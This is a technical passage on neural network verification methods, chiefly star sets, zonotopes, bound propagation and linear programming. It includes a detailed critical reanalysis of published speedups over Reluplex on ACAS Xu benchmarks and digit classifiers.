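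Joint constraints can still be useful because they can reduce the number of splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) generates them for only a few neurons. It chooses those neurons using rules that normally decide where to split, since these rules are already meant to identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on digit classifiers and took 17% less time. The baseline was Marabou without the addition, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with β-CROWN.

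Cutting planes, a standard tool in integer programming, are inequalities that hold for every real solution but exclude part of the relaxation. Bound propagation can include them through multipliers, just as it does with splits. In the two-input example, let γ be a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Since the triangles give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2,

y ≤ (1 - γ)(x1 + 2) + 2γ ≤ 3 - γ

and γ = 1 gives the exact maximum, 2. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN combines two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, with tuned slopes and splitting. NeuralSAT borrows a related technique from logic solvers, conflict-driven clause learning, which records combinations of neuron states that led to a dead end so that the search does not try them again.

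*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to discard parts of the input region during branch and bound. The two-input example shows why this can help. The relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so a violation of y ≤ 2.5 is possible only where x1 > 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard the rest of the square and recompute the ranges for x1 in [0.5, 1]. Both z1 and z2 now lie in [-0.5, 2], and the new triangles give

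y ≤ 0.8(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4

which proves the property without a single split or joint constraint. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the developers' own estimate of the benefit: on networks that serve as stability certificates for control systems, clipping can cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

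## What tight bounds cost in linear programs

To get the tightest bounds possible when each neuron is relaxed separately, the approximate star method must use an LP solver to find the range of every unstable neuron. A zonotope method needs no solver. Tran and colleagues ran both methods and the exact star method in the same program, NNV, on properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu, each of which holds on 42 of the 45 networks.

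| Method | Property 3 proved on | Time for all 45 networks | Property 4 proved on | Time for all 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 networks | 3 s | 1 network | 5 s |
| Approximate star | 29 networks | 52 s | 32 networks | 19 s |
| Exact star | 42 networks | 1,371 s | 42 networks | 470 s |

On property 3, the approximate star method took about 17 times as long as the zonotope method, and the exact star method took about 26 times as long as the approximate one. Most attempts to speed up star-based verification therefore try to solve fewer LPs or solve them faster.

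### How many LPs, and how large

An ACAS Xu input has five coefficients, so the zonotope formula adds up five numbers per range. A star set needs two LPs per range, so one approximate pass through 300 neurons takes up to 600 LPs. The 100 LPs in the first layer can be skipped because the input set is a box, for which the zonotope formula is exact.

The LPs grow from layer to layer because each unstable neuron adds one variable and three constraints. If all neurons are unstable, the LPs have 55 variables and 160 constraints for the ranges in the second hidden layer, 255 and 760 for those in the sixth, and 305 and 910 for the final check against the unsafe region.

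The exact method's LPs stay at five variables and at most about 310 constraints, but there are far more of them. For property 9, the tree of splits ends in 338,600 star sets and so has 338,599 forks. Confirming that each fork is real and then checking each final star set takes at least 677,000 LPs. These are quick to solve, though: on the instance with 484,555 final star sets, Bak and colleagues needed 655 seconds on a single thread, or about 1.4 milliseconds per final star set, including all the earlier LPs.

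The exact method solves many small LPs, and the approximate method solves fewer, larger ones. Solving fewer LPs has limited benefit on ACAS Xu. The approximate method could prove only 68 of the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, and Bak and colleagues found that exact enumeration was quick on those too. On the instance where the two methods' times differed most, they were 3.1 and 1.2 seconds. Image networks have many more neurons. The 224 × 224 × 32 ImageStar mentioned earlier has 1.6 million values, so finding all their ranges takes 3.2 million LPs before any splitting begins.

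The exact method needs the solver only to determine whether a neuron's input can be positive, negative or both. The approximate method also needs the values of l and u at unstable neurons, because they determine the triangle. A shortcut that finds only the possible signs can therefore help the exact method at every neuron, but it helps the approximate method only at stable ones.

### Estimating ranges without a solver

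The simplest shortcut ignores every constraint that links the predicate variables and keeps only each variable's own range. The verifier can then estimate the range of a neuron's input with a sum, setting each variable to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest for the upper bound or smallest for the lower bound. Tran and colleagues added this estimate to NNV in 2020. If the estimated range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and the verifier skips its LPs. This loses no tightness, because ReLU is linear over a stable neuron's whole range, even if the estimate of that range is loose. If the estimated range includes zero, the verifier can still solve the LPs.

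In the two-input example, the approximate star method gives y = α3 + α4, with α3 and α4 each in [0, 2]. The estimated range of y is [0, 4], the same as with interval arithmetic, because the estimate ignores how α3 and α4 depend on α1 and α2.

An enclosing zonotope keeps some of that dependence. The zonotope pre-filter in NNV carries one alongside the star set and consults it before calling the solver. With the DeepZ rule, the zonotope's range for y is [-1, 3], which has a better upper end than [0, 4] and a worse lower end. Which estimate helps depends on the next neuron:

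- If the next neuron's input is y - 3.5, the zonotope gives [-4.5, -0.5] and shows that the neuron is always inactive. The estimate from the predicate variables gives [-3.5, 0.5], which leaves the question open.
- If the input is y + 0.5, the estimate from the predicate variables gives [0.5, 4.5] and shows that the neuron is always active, while the zonotope gives [-0.5, 3.5].
- If the input is y - 2.5, both ranges include zero, so the verifier has to solve LPs.

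In the last case the LPs give [-2.5, 0.5], which is also the overlap of the two estimates. Intersecting the estimates would have given the same range without a solver, but a verifier could not have determined that before solving the LPs.

### What each shortcut saves in exact analysis

Bak and colleagues measured the effect of such shortcuts one at a time in nnenum. All their versions visit the same paths through the network, so the differences come from the computation needed to decide where to split.

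The first version of the method makes two copies of the star set, adds x_i ≥ 0 to one and x_i ≤ 0 to the other, and uses the solver to check whether each copy is empty. The next version also solves two LPs, but it avoids the copying by computing the minimum and maximum of x_i instead.

A third version moves a *witness*, one concrete point in the star set, through the network along with the set. If the witness has a positive x_i, the neuron's input can be positive, and the verifier only needs to find the minimum. In the diamond of the two-input example, the witness α = (0.5, 0.25) has z1 = 0.75. One LP finds that the minimum of z1 is -2, at α = (-1, -1), so the neuron is unstable. The verifier keeps the old witness for the half where z1 is positive and uses the minimising point as the witness for the other half. It solves a second LP only if the witness has x_i exactly zero.

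The zonotope pre-filter, which comes next, needs hardly any extra storage in the exact method, because the enclosing zonotope can share the star set's centre and directions and differ only in the allowed values of α. The star set's predicate contains all the cuts, but the zonotope restricts α only to a box, so the zonotope gets looser relative to the star set with every cut.

The verifier can also find the ranges of all the neurons in a layer as soon as it has applied the layer's weights. A neuron that is stable over a set is also stable over every part of it, so the verifier need not check it again after earlier neurons have split the set. If ten earlier neurons each split every piece in two, one check replaces 1,024. The drawback is that the verifier must recompute the ranges of unstable neurons after each split.

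The last change shrinks the zonotope's box after each cut. Suppose α1 and α2 are in [-1, 1] and a cut requires α1 + α2 ≥ 1. Neither variable can exceed 1, so neither can be negative, and the box shrinks to [0, 1] for both variables. For a neuron with input α1 + α2 + 1, the formula now gives [1, 3] instead of [-1, 3], which proves that the neuron is stable. This calculation uses only the new cut and needs no solver. A more thorough version uses all the cuts to find the smallest possible box, but it takes two LPs per predicate variable, or ten for every cut in an ACAS Xu network.

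The table gives each version's running times in seconds for properties 3 and 1 on network 1-1, and how many instances of properties 1 to 4 it solved within ten minutes. Each version builds on the one in the row above, except that the two ways of shrinking the box are alternatives.

| Version | Property 3 | Property 1 | Solved, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness test on two copies | 526 | over 600 | 124 |
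| Minimum and maximum | 232 | 399 | 131 |
| Witness | 116 | 166 | 147 |
| Zonotope pre-filter | 80 | 159 | 147 |
| Ranges for the whole layer | 58 | 129 | 152 |
| Smaller box, using LPs | 103 | 65 | 157 |
| Smaller box, without LPs | 58 | 50 | 166 |
| Same, on 12 threads | 12 | 10 | 180 |

The witness roughly halves the time on both properties, as expected, since it halves the number of LPs. The pre-filter is less dependable, saving about 30% on property 3 but only 4% on property 1, where the zonotope has apparently become so loose that its ranges nearly always include zero. Bak and colleagues saw the same pattern on their slowest instances, which is why they shrank the box. Shrinking the box cuts the time for property 1 from 129 seconds to 50 but makes no difference to property 3. On property 3, finding the smallest box with LPs takes more time than it saves.

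Together, the changes make the single-threaded program about nine times as fast on property 3, without altering the star sets it computes. A slow exact analysis may therefore owe more to the implementation than to star sets. The choice of solver also matters. Bak and colleagues used GLPK, which is free, and think that Gurobi, a commercial solver used by some other verifiers, is probably faster. They knew of no LP solver that was both fast and safe against rounding errors. Some interval-based verifiers guard against these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

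### Reusing and batching LPs

Before any split, the LPs that determine the ranges in one layer all share the same constraints and differ only in what they maximise or minimise. The best corner for one LP is therefore a feasible starting point for the next. A solver that keeps this corner can skip the search for a first feasible point and often needs only a few more steps. A split adds only one constraint, so much of the earlier work can still be useful even if the old corner is no longer feasible.

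In the approximate method, the LPs of a layer are also independent of each other, so a program can prepare them together and pass them to the solver as a batch. n2v, a new tool from the group behind NNV, does this. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a Python successor to NNV with a "batched HiGHS-backed linear-programming pipeline", where HiGHS is an open-source LP solver. The developers' description doesn't include how much time this saves. Batching can reduce the overhead of setting up each LP, which matters most when the LPs are small, but it doesn't reduce the number of LPs or the work of solving each one.

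### Solving only some of the LPs

The relaxed star method solves fewer LPs but produces looser bounds. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* introduced it for networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pavement. The user chooses what percentage of the LPs to skip, and the verifier estimates those ranges instead. In NNV, this setting runs from 0 (most precise) to 1 (fastest).

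In the two-input example, LPs give the neuron with input y - 2.5 a range of [-2.5, 0.5], and its triangle has an area of 0.625. Without LPs, the estimate from the predicate variables is [-2.5, 1.5], which triples the area to 1.875. Skipping LPs can also create work later. If the input were y - 3.5, LPs would show that the neuron is inactive, but the estimate would make it look unstable. The verifier would then add a variable and three constraints that every later LP has to include.

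The method should therefore do best when the verifier uses its LPs on the neurons with the worst estimates. It reduces only the time the verifier takes to solve LPs. The paper reports significant savings for networks whose ReLU layers take up most of the analysis, including ordinary image classifiers. It also recommends designing networks with fewer ReLU layers and with average pooling instead of max pooling, because average pooling needs no LPs.

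VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a guide to using NNV on segmentation networks, warns that even the relaxed method may be intractable for full street-scene models and recommends NNV's probabilistic mode for them. Its example sets the relaxation to 0.5 and allows each pixel to change by only 0.005.

Another star-based verifier, NeVer2, has moved further away from LPs. According to NeVerTools' *Command-line interface*, NeVer2's first algorithm combined star sets with linear programming. The next version adds symbolic interval propagation and a search that refines the approximation where necessary. The developers entered this version in the 2024 competition.

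### Starting loose and tightening

A verifier can use more than one level of precision, and Property 1 of ACAS Xu shows why a loose analysis is worth trying first. On network 1-1, Bak and colleagues observed that the "clear of conflict" score always stays below 1, far from the limit of 1,500, so almost any bound is enough to prove the property. Neurify, which uses symbolic intervals, took 0.1 seconds, while nnenum went through every path and took 10 seconds on 12 threads.

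Later versions of nnenum also try over-approximations. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool as combining three types of zonotopes with the triangle relaxation of star sets and with parallel splitting. Using several types of zonotopes makes sense because two loose enclosures can each exclude values that the other allows, as the ranges [-1, 3] and [0, 4] for y do. As in branch and bound, an over-approximation that succeeds on a half-processed star set lets the verifier skip the whole subtree below it, while a failed attempt only adds time. The slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* present this choice between splitting and approximating as the main challenge, since neither is always best.

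NNV makes the choice for the problem as a whole. In the 2026 competition, it generally went through these stages:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of inputs and look for a violation.
2. If there is none, compute a relaxed star set, with only some of the LPs.
3. If that does not prove the property, compute a tighter approximate star set with the zonotope pre-filter.
4. If that fails too, use the exact method where possible, until it reaches an answer or the time limit.

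The developers adjusted the procedure for each benchmark, so for some networks the reachability analysis started with a tighter method or even the exact one.

A proof from stage 2 or 3 is as valid as one from the exact method, and a failed attempt adds little time. In the 2020 experiment on property 3, running the approximate method first on every network would have added less than 4% to the exact method's time. But the benefit on ACAS Xu may also be small, because a fast exact method quickly finishes most of the instances that the approximate method can prove. Stages 2 and 3 matter more for larger networks, where the exact method may never finish.

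### Why graphics processors help less

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. Bound propagation suits GPUs well because every subproblem goes through the same matrix products in the same order, which lets a verifier process thousands of subproblems together. Zonotopes have the same advantage. The verifier CORA, for example, propagates them in batches and runs all its operations on the GPU.

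LPs are harder to process like this. The simplex method, the classical algorithm for solving them, moves from corner to corner of the permitted region until no neighbouring corner is better. Each step depends on the result of the last, and two LPs of the same size can require different sequences and numbers of steps. The LPs in the exact star method are also so small that there is little work to divide up within each one. Ordinary processor cores are better suited to LPs because each core can follow its own sequence of steps, and star-based verifiers usually run in parallel this way.

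Bound propagation can stop tuning its slopes at any point, so the verifier can also run a fixed number of gradient steps on the whole batch and use the resulting bounds. If the ordinary simplex method stops early while maximising, the value at the corner it has reached may be below the maximum, so it can't be used as an upper bound. Methods that work on the dual problem avoid this, and tuning slopes is in effect one of them. Some LP algorithms consist mainly of matrix products and suit GPUs better than simplex does, so the obstacle is the usual choice of solver more than linear programming itself.

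The tools in the competitions divide their work between the GPU and CPU accordingly. Müller and colleagues report that the verifier MN-BaB ran its bound propagation entirely on the GPU but used the CPU to compute multi-neuron constraints and to refine individual ranges with a solver. In 2026, NNV used the GPU only in its probabilistic mode, which needs no LPs.

Hardware also affects how fairly tools can be compared. The 2026 organisers offered machines of equal cost, including one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and one with 32 cores and a GPU. nnenum ran on the first and NNV on the second, so NNV's star-based methods, which did not use the GPU, had half as many cores for solving LPs.

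## Where the reported speedups over Reluplex come from

Papers on star sets usually compare their speed with that of Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues. In 2019, Tran and colleagues reported that on ACAS Xu the exact star method was on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, and the approximate method 118 times as fast. *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) reported speedups of 20 to 1,400 times. These ratios combine the effect of star sets with those of extra processor cores, the choice of test cases and, for the approximate method, being allowed to return "unknown".

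### How Reluplex works

Reluplex searches for one input that violates the property. It gives each ReLU neuron two variables, z for its input and h for its output. The affine layers become linear equations, and the input set and the unsafe region become bounds on the variables. Without the conditions h = max(0, z), this would be an ordinary linear program. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method so that it can break those conditions for a while and repair them later:

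1. Start with values that satisfy all the equations, even if some lie outside their bounds.
2. Move variables back within their bounds by ordinary simplex steps, which keep the equations true.
3. When every bound holds, look for a neuron where h differs from max(0, z), and change either h or z to repair it. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case return to step 2.
4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into a branch with z ≥ 0 and a branch with z ≤ 0.
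5. Stop when all the conditions hold, since the values then describe a real violation. If a branch contradicts itself, go back and try another. If every branch does, the property is true.

Solvers of this kind answer SAT if a violation exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT is the good news.

In the two-input example, let the unsafe region be y ≥ 1.5. All variables start at 0, which makes y too small. Reluplex raises y to 1.5, and h1 with it, because y = h1 + h2. Now h1 is 1.5 while z1 is still 0. Reluplex can raise z1 to 1.5 by setting, for example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. With these inputs z2 is 0.5 while h2 is still 0, so Reluplex sets h2 to 0.5, which raises y to 2. Every condition now holds, so Reluplex has found the counterexample (1, 0.5) without splitting.

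If the unsafe region is y ≥ 2.5, no repair can succeed and Reluplex eventually has to split. The three pieces that were enough for branch and bound are enough here too.

Reluplex keeps tightening the bounds during the search, which often settles neurons without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. When the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex also finds which split caused the contradiction, so it can undo several splits at once.

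Reluplex answers one yes-or-no question and can stop at the first violation, while the exact star method of 2019 always builds the entire output set before checking for violations.

### The 2019 experiment

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 instances, all of which they list as true, so Reluplex could never stop early. They used an Amazon cloud machine with 96 cores. The exact star method and the older polytope method each got 90 cores, and the approximate methods got one. Reluplex does not run in parallel. The time limit was one hour for polytopes and 24 hours for Reluplex. Running times are reported in seconds.

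| Property, network | Reluplex | Polytopes | Exact stars | Approximate stars | Other approximate methods that proved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1-1 | 5,986 | over 3,600 | 1,481 | 13.8 | Zonotope, DeepPoly |
| 2, 1-3 | 1,102 | over 3,600 | 77 | 6.0 (unknown) | None |
| 2, 2-1 | 1,173 | over 3,600 | 52 | 5.9 | None |
| 2, 2-2 | 634 | over 3,600 | 36 | 5.8 | None |
| 2, 2-3 | 1,014 | over 3,600 | 36 | 5.8 (unknown) | None |
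| 2, 5-1 | 1,097 | over 3,600 | 18 | 5.8 (unknown) | None |
| 3, 1-5 | 393 | 1,520 | 33 | 5.9 | None |
| 3, 2-2 | 451 | over 3,600 | 44 | 5.7 | None |
| 3, 2-3 | 293 | 2,759 | 37 | 5.7 | None |
| 3, 2-8 | 653 | 1,153 | 31 | 7.5 | Zonotope, DeepPoly |
| 3, 2-9 | 61 | 233 | 6.3 | 5.9 | Zonotope, DeepPoly |
| 3, 3-7 | 357 | 1,116 | 14 | 6.0 | DeepPoly |
| 3, 3-8 | 149 | 770 | 15 | 5.8 | None |
| 3, 3-9 | 715 | 1,664 | 41 | 6.1 | None |
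| 3, 4-9 | 489 | 1,099 | 22 | 5.6 | Zonotope, DeepPoly |
| 3, 5-1 | 585 | 1,005 | 18 | 5.8 | None |
| 3, 5-7 | 42 | 275 | 7.7 | 5.5 | Zonotope, DeepPoly |

The paper's property numbers seem not to match the standard ones. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), from the same group, reports that property 2 is false on all five networks listed for it in the table. The Reluplex times in the first six rows are all about 3% below the times that the group published in 2020 for property 3. The times in the other rows resemble those for property 4. On network 2-8, for example, Reluplex took 653 seconds in the table, while the 2020 times were 549 seconds for property 4 and 83 seconds for property 3. The table is therefore safer to read as results on 17 ACAS Xu instances than as results on particular properties.

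### Averages and totals

The headline speedup of 18.9 is the average of the 17 individual ratios, which range from 4 to 62. Reluplex took 15,194 seconds in total and the exact star method took 1,970, so the star method was 7.7 times as fast by total time.

Nearly all of the difference comes from network 1-1 in the first row, which has the lowest ratio, 4, and takes up three quarters of the star method's total time. Without it, the totals give a speedup of 18.8. Both calculations are valid, since the average ratio describes a typical instance and the total describes how long the whole batch takes. But one instance out of 17 can more than halve the result, so the batch is a weak basis for a general claim.

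That row is also the most doubtful. The zonotope method proved the row's property in 2019 but could not prove property 3 on the same network in 2020, so the star and zonotope entries may well be for property 1, as labelled. If the Reluplex time is for property 3, as its length suggests, the row compares times for two different problems.

### One core, ten cores, ninety cores

For network 2-8, Tran and colleagues also varied the number of cores:

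| Method | Cores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 s |
| Exact stars | 1 | 790 s |
| Exact stars | 10 | 80 s |
| Exact stars | 90 | 31 s |

On one core, the exact star method was slower than Reluplex, so the reported 21-fold speedup on this instance is due entirely to parallel computing. Ten cores made the method almost ten times as fast as one, but going from 10 to 90 made it only another 2.6 times as fast, because working layer by layer leaves some cores idle. The 90-core run took 31 seconds and so occupied about 2,800 core-seconds, over four times what Reluplex used.

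The paper gives single-core times only for this instance. If the cores help about as much elsewhere, roughly 25-fold, they would account for the whole average speedup of 18.9 too. Star sets are easy to process in parallel, and someone with 90 cores does get the answer sooner, so I would not call the comparison unfair. But anyone can also run Reluplex in parallel by cutting the input set into pieces and giving each piece to a separate copy, and its successor Marabou does something similar.

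### Polytopes on the same cores

The polytope and exact star methods both ran on 90 cores and split the sets in the same way, so the number of cores does not explain the difference in their speed. Stars were more than 70 times as fast on average. This average understates the gap because each polytope timeout is counted as one hour. On the ten instances the polytope method finished, stars were 36 to 80 times as fast, with an average of about 50.

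The polytope method on 90 cores was slower than Reluplex on one core in all ten cases, so 90 cores would not have been enough to beat Reluplex without a better representation. On network 2-8, star sets beat Reluplex only with the extra cores.

The factor of 50 to 70 is the speedup over one way of handling polytopes, which converts back and forth between inequalities and corners. The face-lattice paper instead keeps the polytope in the input space, together with the matrix and shift that map it to the current layer, and never computes inequalities for the outputs. Star sets use the same idea, but the face-lattice method also stores the polytope's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, so it can tell whether a neuron splits the set by checking the corners, without solving an LP.

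On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with eight processor threads for each method, face lattices took 511 seconds for property 3 and 296 for property 4, while the exact star method took 7,457 and 1,157 seconds. The two methods produced the same number of sets on every network in the published tables that both completed. So the conversion made the old polytope methods slow, and a polytope method that avoids it can be faster than star sets. According to the paper, however, face lattices become complicated in high dimensions, and the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs.

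### What the factor of 118 includes

The approximate star method ran on a single core, so parallel computing does not explain its 118-fold average speedup. But unlike Reluplex, the method is incomplete. It returned "unknown" on three of the 17 instances, and the average includes those times. Over the 14 instances it proved, the average speedup is about 104.

Getting all 17 answers requires running a complete method on the remaining three. Using exact stars on 90 cores for those three brings the total to about 240 seconds, 63 times less than Reluplex. Much of this gain again comes from network 1-1, where the approximate method took 14 seconds and the exact one took 1,481.

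A speedup means little without the number of instances proved. By the same measure of speed, zonotopes were on average 12,734 times as fast as Reluplex, but they proved only 5 of the 17 instances. DeepPoly proved 6 and approximate stars proved 14.

Tran and colleagues re-implemented the zonotope and DeepPoly methods in NNV to plot their reachable sets. Their version of DeepPoly took about 6 seconds per instance, almost the same as approximate stars. They explain that both have to solve optimisation problems to find each neuron's range, although the original DeepPoly needs no LP solver. The times are therefore weak evidence of how fast the original tools are. The ranking of the methods by number of proofs is more believable, because it follows from the shapes of the relaxations.

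### The 2020 experiment

A year later, Tran and colleagues tested properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer. They also added Marabou and ReluVal to the comparison.

Marabou is the successor of Reluplex. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes Marabou's main addition as a divide-and-conquer mode, which repeatedly splits the input set and solves the pieces in parallel. By 2024, Marabou had moved further from Reluplex. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists a specialised convex optimisation procedure and over-approximation among Marabou's techniques. Other work also builds on Reluplex, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

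ReluVal is the verifier that Wang and colleagues built from their two remedies for loose intervals, propagating formulas and cutting the input set.

| Method | Property 3 proved on | Total time | Property 4 proved on | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 networks | 28,454 s | 42 networks | 11,880 s |
| Marabou | 42 | 19,466 s | 42 | 8,470 s |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 42 | 111,880 s | 42 | 25,110 s |
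| ReluVal | 42 | 416 s | 42 | 27 s |
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| DeepPoly, as re-implemented | 19 or 10 | 72 s | 0 | 7 s |
| Zonotope, as re-implemented | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |

The five complete methods also refuted both properties on the other three networks. The paper's text mistakenly says that SAT marks safe networks and UNSAT unsafe ones, which would make both properties false on 42 networks. Katz and colleagues use UNSAT for a property that holds, and had already proved both properties on 42 networks.

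The two counts for DeepPoly also come from the paper, which gives 19 in the text and the detailed results but 10 in the summary table. Three of the 19, on networks 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3, are odd because approximate stars returned "unknown" there. If both methods work as described and the star method finds its ranges with LPs, DeepPoly cannot prove anything that approximate stars miss. Either DeepPoly's three verdicts are wrong or NNV's approximate star sets were looser than they should have been.

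The exact star method was 20.7 times as fast as Reluplex on property 3 and 25.3 times as fast on property 4. These are ratios of total times, unlike the average from 2019. The speedup disappears on the three networks that violate the properties, where both methods took between 1 and about 3 seconds.

The largest ratio for a complete competitor is 81.6, against Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode. It depends heavily on network 1-1, which accounts for two thirds of that mode's total time on property 3. Without that network, the ratio is about 39. The ratio also depends on the mode's settings. The face-lattice paper used the default parameters and notes that the best number of cuts differs from network to network.

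Approximate stars were 547 times as fast as Reluplex on property 3, but they left 16 networks undecided, including the three where the property is false. Those 16 networks took up 1,171 of the exact method's 1,371 seconds. Deciding every network by running the approximate method first and the exact method on the remaining 16 would therefore take about 1,223 seconds, which is about 23 times as fast as Reluplex.

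### What fewer LPs contributed

In 2020, NNV used four cores to match an average speedup over Reluplex that had required 90 cores the year before. Tran and colleagues had reduced the number of LPs by first estimating ranges from the predicate variables. The instances and the hardware also changed, so the two averages alone can't show how much solving fewer LPs helped.

The face-lattice paper allows a better comparison, because it ran what appears to be an earlier version of NNV on the same processor model about a month before. Some of its times for property 3 are below, in seconds.

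| Network | Star sets | Earlier run, 8 threads | Later run, 4 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 70,631 | 1,463 | 399 |
| 4-3 | 20,746 | 618 | 99 |
| 2-2 | 6,861 | 126 | 21 |
| 5-7 | 88 | 1 | 1.8 |

Both runs produced the same number of star sets, so the later version did not save time by splitting less. Over all 45 networks, it was about five times as fast on property 3 and 2.5 times as fast on property 4, without using more of the processor. The speedup most likely came from solving fewer LPs, the improvement the NNV paper describes, but other changes to the code may have contributed. The later version was no faster on network 5-7, which produced only 88 star sets.

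Four cores can make a program at most about four times as fast, so the later version would need no more than 5,484 seconds for property 3 on a single core. That is still about five times as fast as Reluplex. The same rough calculation gives a factor of about six for property 4. The 2020 version of the exact star method would therefore have been faster than Reluplex even on a single core, unlike the 2019 version on network 2-8.

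The exact star method seems to be faster because each step takes much less computation, even though Reluplex seems to search more efficiently. Katz and colleagues counted 52,080 Reluplex splits for property 3 over 42 networks, or about 0.54 seconds per split. The exact star method ended up with about 295,500 star sets on the 42 networks where the property holds, so it split nearly six times as often. But each star set took at most 18 milliseconds of processor time, about a thirtieth of the time Reluplex spent on a split. Reluplex has to keep the variables of all 300 neurons consistent in one large system of equations, whereas the LPs in the exact star method have only five variables.

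### Larger input sets

The 2020 comparison leaves out properties 1 and 2, partly because of their long running times. Both cover a much larger set of inputs, which the exact star method has to split into many more pieces. The face-lattice paper includes them, with a limit of five hours per network, and there Reluplex did better than exact stars. On property 1, Reluplex finished 28 of the 45 networks and exact stars only 14, even with eight threads. On network 1-9, Reluplex took 731 seconds and exact stars 12,393. The later version of NNV would presumably have done better, but a fivefold speedup would still have left it slower than Reluplex on that network.

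On network 2-2, Reluplex found a violation of property 2 in 14 seconds, while the exact star method, which works layer by layer, timed out.

Building the whole set saves time when a second property covers the same inputs, as property 2 does here. On network 1-1, exact stars took 4,203 seconds for property 1, while Reluplex took 1,875. Property 2 then took exact stars only another 9 seconds, while Reluplex took 4,888. Exact stars were therefore faster for the two properties together, at 4,212 seconds against 6,763.

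### ReluVal

In the 2020 experiment, ReluVal settled every instance and was about three times as fast as the exact star method on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4. The exact star method was faster on only two of the 45 networks for property 3, including network 3-6, where it took 8 seconds and ReluVal took 139.

Wang and colleagues designed ReluVal to avoid solvers. It cuts the input range into pieces, and before each cut it tests the midpoint of the current piece for a violation. When an output can only rise or only fall as some input grows, checking the two ends of that input's range is enough. Threads process the pieces in parallel, and work moves from busy threads to idle ones. Liu and colleagues point out that ReluVal's lower and upper formulas correspond to star sets whose predicate variables are the network's inputs. ReluVal differs from the exact star method mainly in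 that it cuts the input range instead of splitting at neurons, and stops cutting as soon as a loose bound is good enough.

Cutting up the input set works well on ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about Marabou, which also subdivides the input set. Marabou did well on ACAS Xu but could not handle the larger image networks in the study.

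ReluVal's reported speedup over Reluplex, 200 times on average, is no more uniform than those for star sets. Across the ten original properties, it ranges from 1 for property 2 to 4,729 for property 6. ReluVal's times also vary between experiments. For property 3, Wang and colleagues report 19,019 seconds over 42 networks, while Tran and colleagues measured 416 seconds over 45. Reluplex's times in the two papers, 35,040 and 28,454 seconds, are much closer. Different versions or settings of ReluVal probably explain the gap between its two times, but that gap is larger than the speedup of exact stars over Reluplex that these experiments were meant to measure.

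ReluVal is an interval-based verifier that rounds its bounds outwards. Wang and colleagues excluded networks 4-2 and 5-3 from their test of property 2, saying that rounding had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples on them. They may have been wrong about 5-3, since Marabou, exact stars and ReluVal itself all report a violation on that network in the face-lattice paper.

The 2019 star-set experiment did not include ReluVal or its faster successor, Neurify, although both were already available. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Neurify was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal and up to 5,000 times as fast as Reluplex. On property 5, for example, Reluplex took 23,213 seconds, ReluVal 217 and Neurify 21. When Tran and colleagues published their speedup of 19 over Reluplex, it was therefore well short of the fastest results on ACAS Xu.

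## How star-based tools compare with other verifiers on images and common benchmarks

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that classifies even small images has hundreds. Reluplex and the older polytope method could not handle that many, so the early image experiments compared approximate star sets with zonotopes and DeepPoly. They measured how large a change each method could prove harmless, or on how many images it could do so, rather than how fast it ran.

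### Handwritten digits

The 2019 test by Tran and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covered five networks and a single image of the digit 1. The table gives the largest change that each method could prove harmless when applied to every pixel value. These limits were found by a search with a tolerance of 0.0001.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
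| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timeout |

On the two middle networks, the approximate star method verified robustness to changes 16% and 24% larger than the zonotope method could, and about 6% larger than DeepPoly could. These differences are small in absolute terms. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0101 is about 2.6 of the 255 grey levels and 0.0087 is about 2.2. On the smallest network, the star method led by only two steps of the search.

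The agreement on the single-layer networks makes sense because the input set is a box, so all three methods start with exact ranges for the first hidden layer and differ only in the lower side of the relaxation. That difference can still affect the result, as the one-input example showed, but here the effect was apparently too small for the search to detect.

### Convolutional networks

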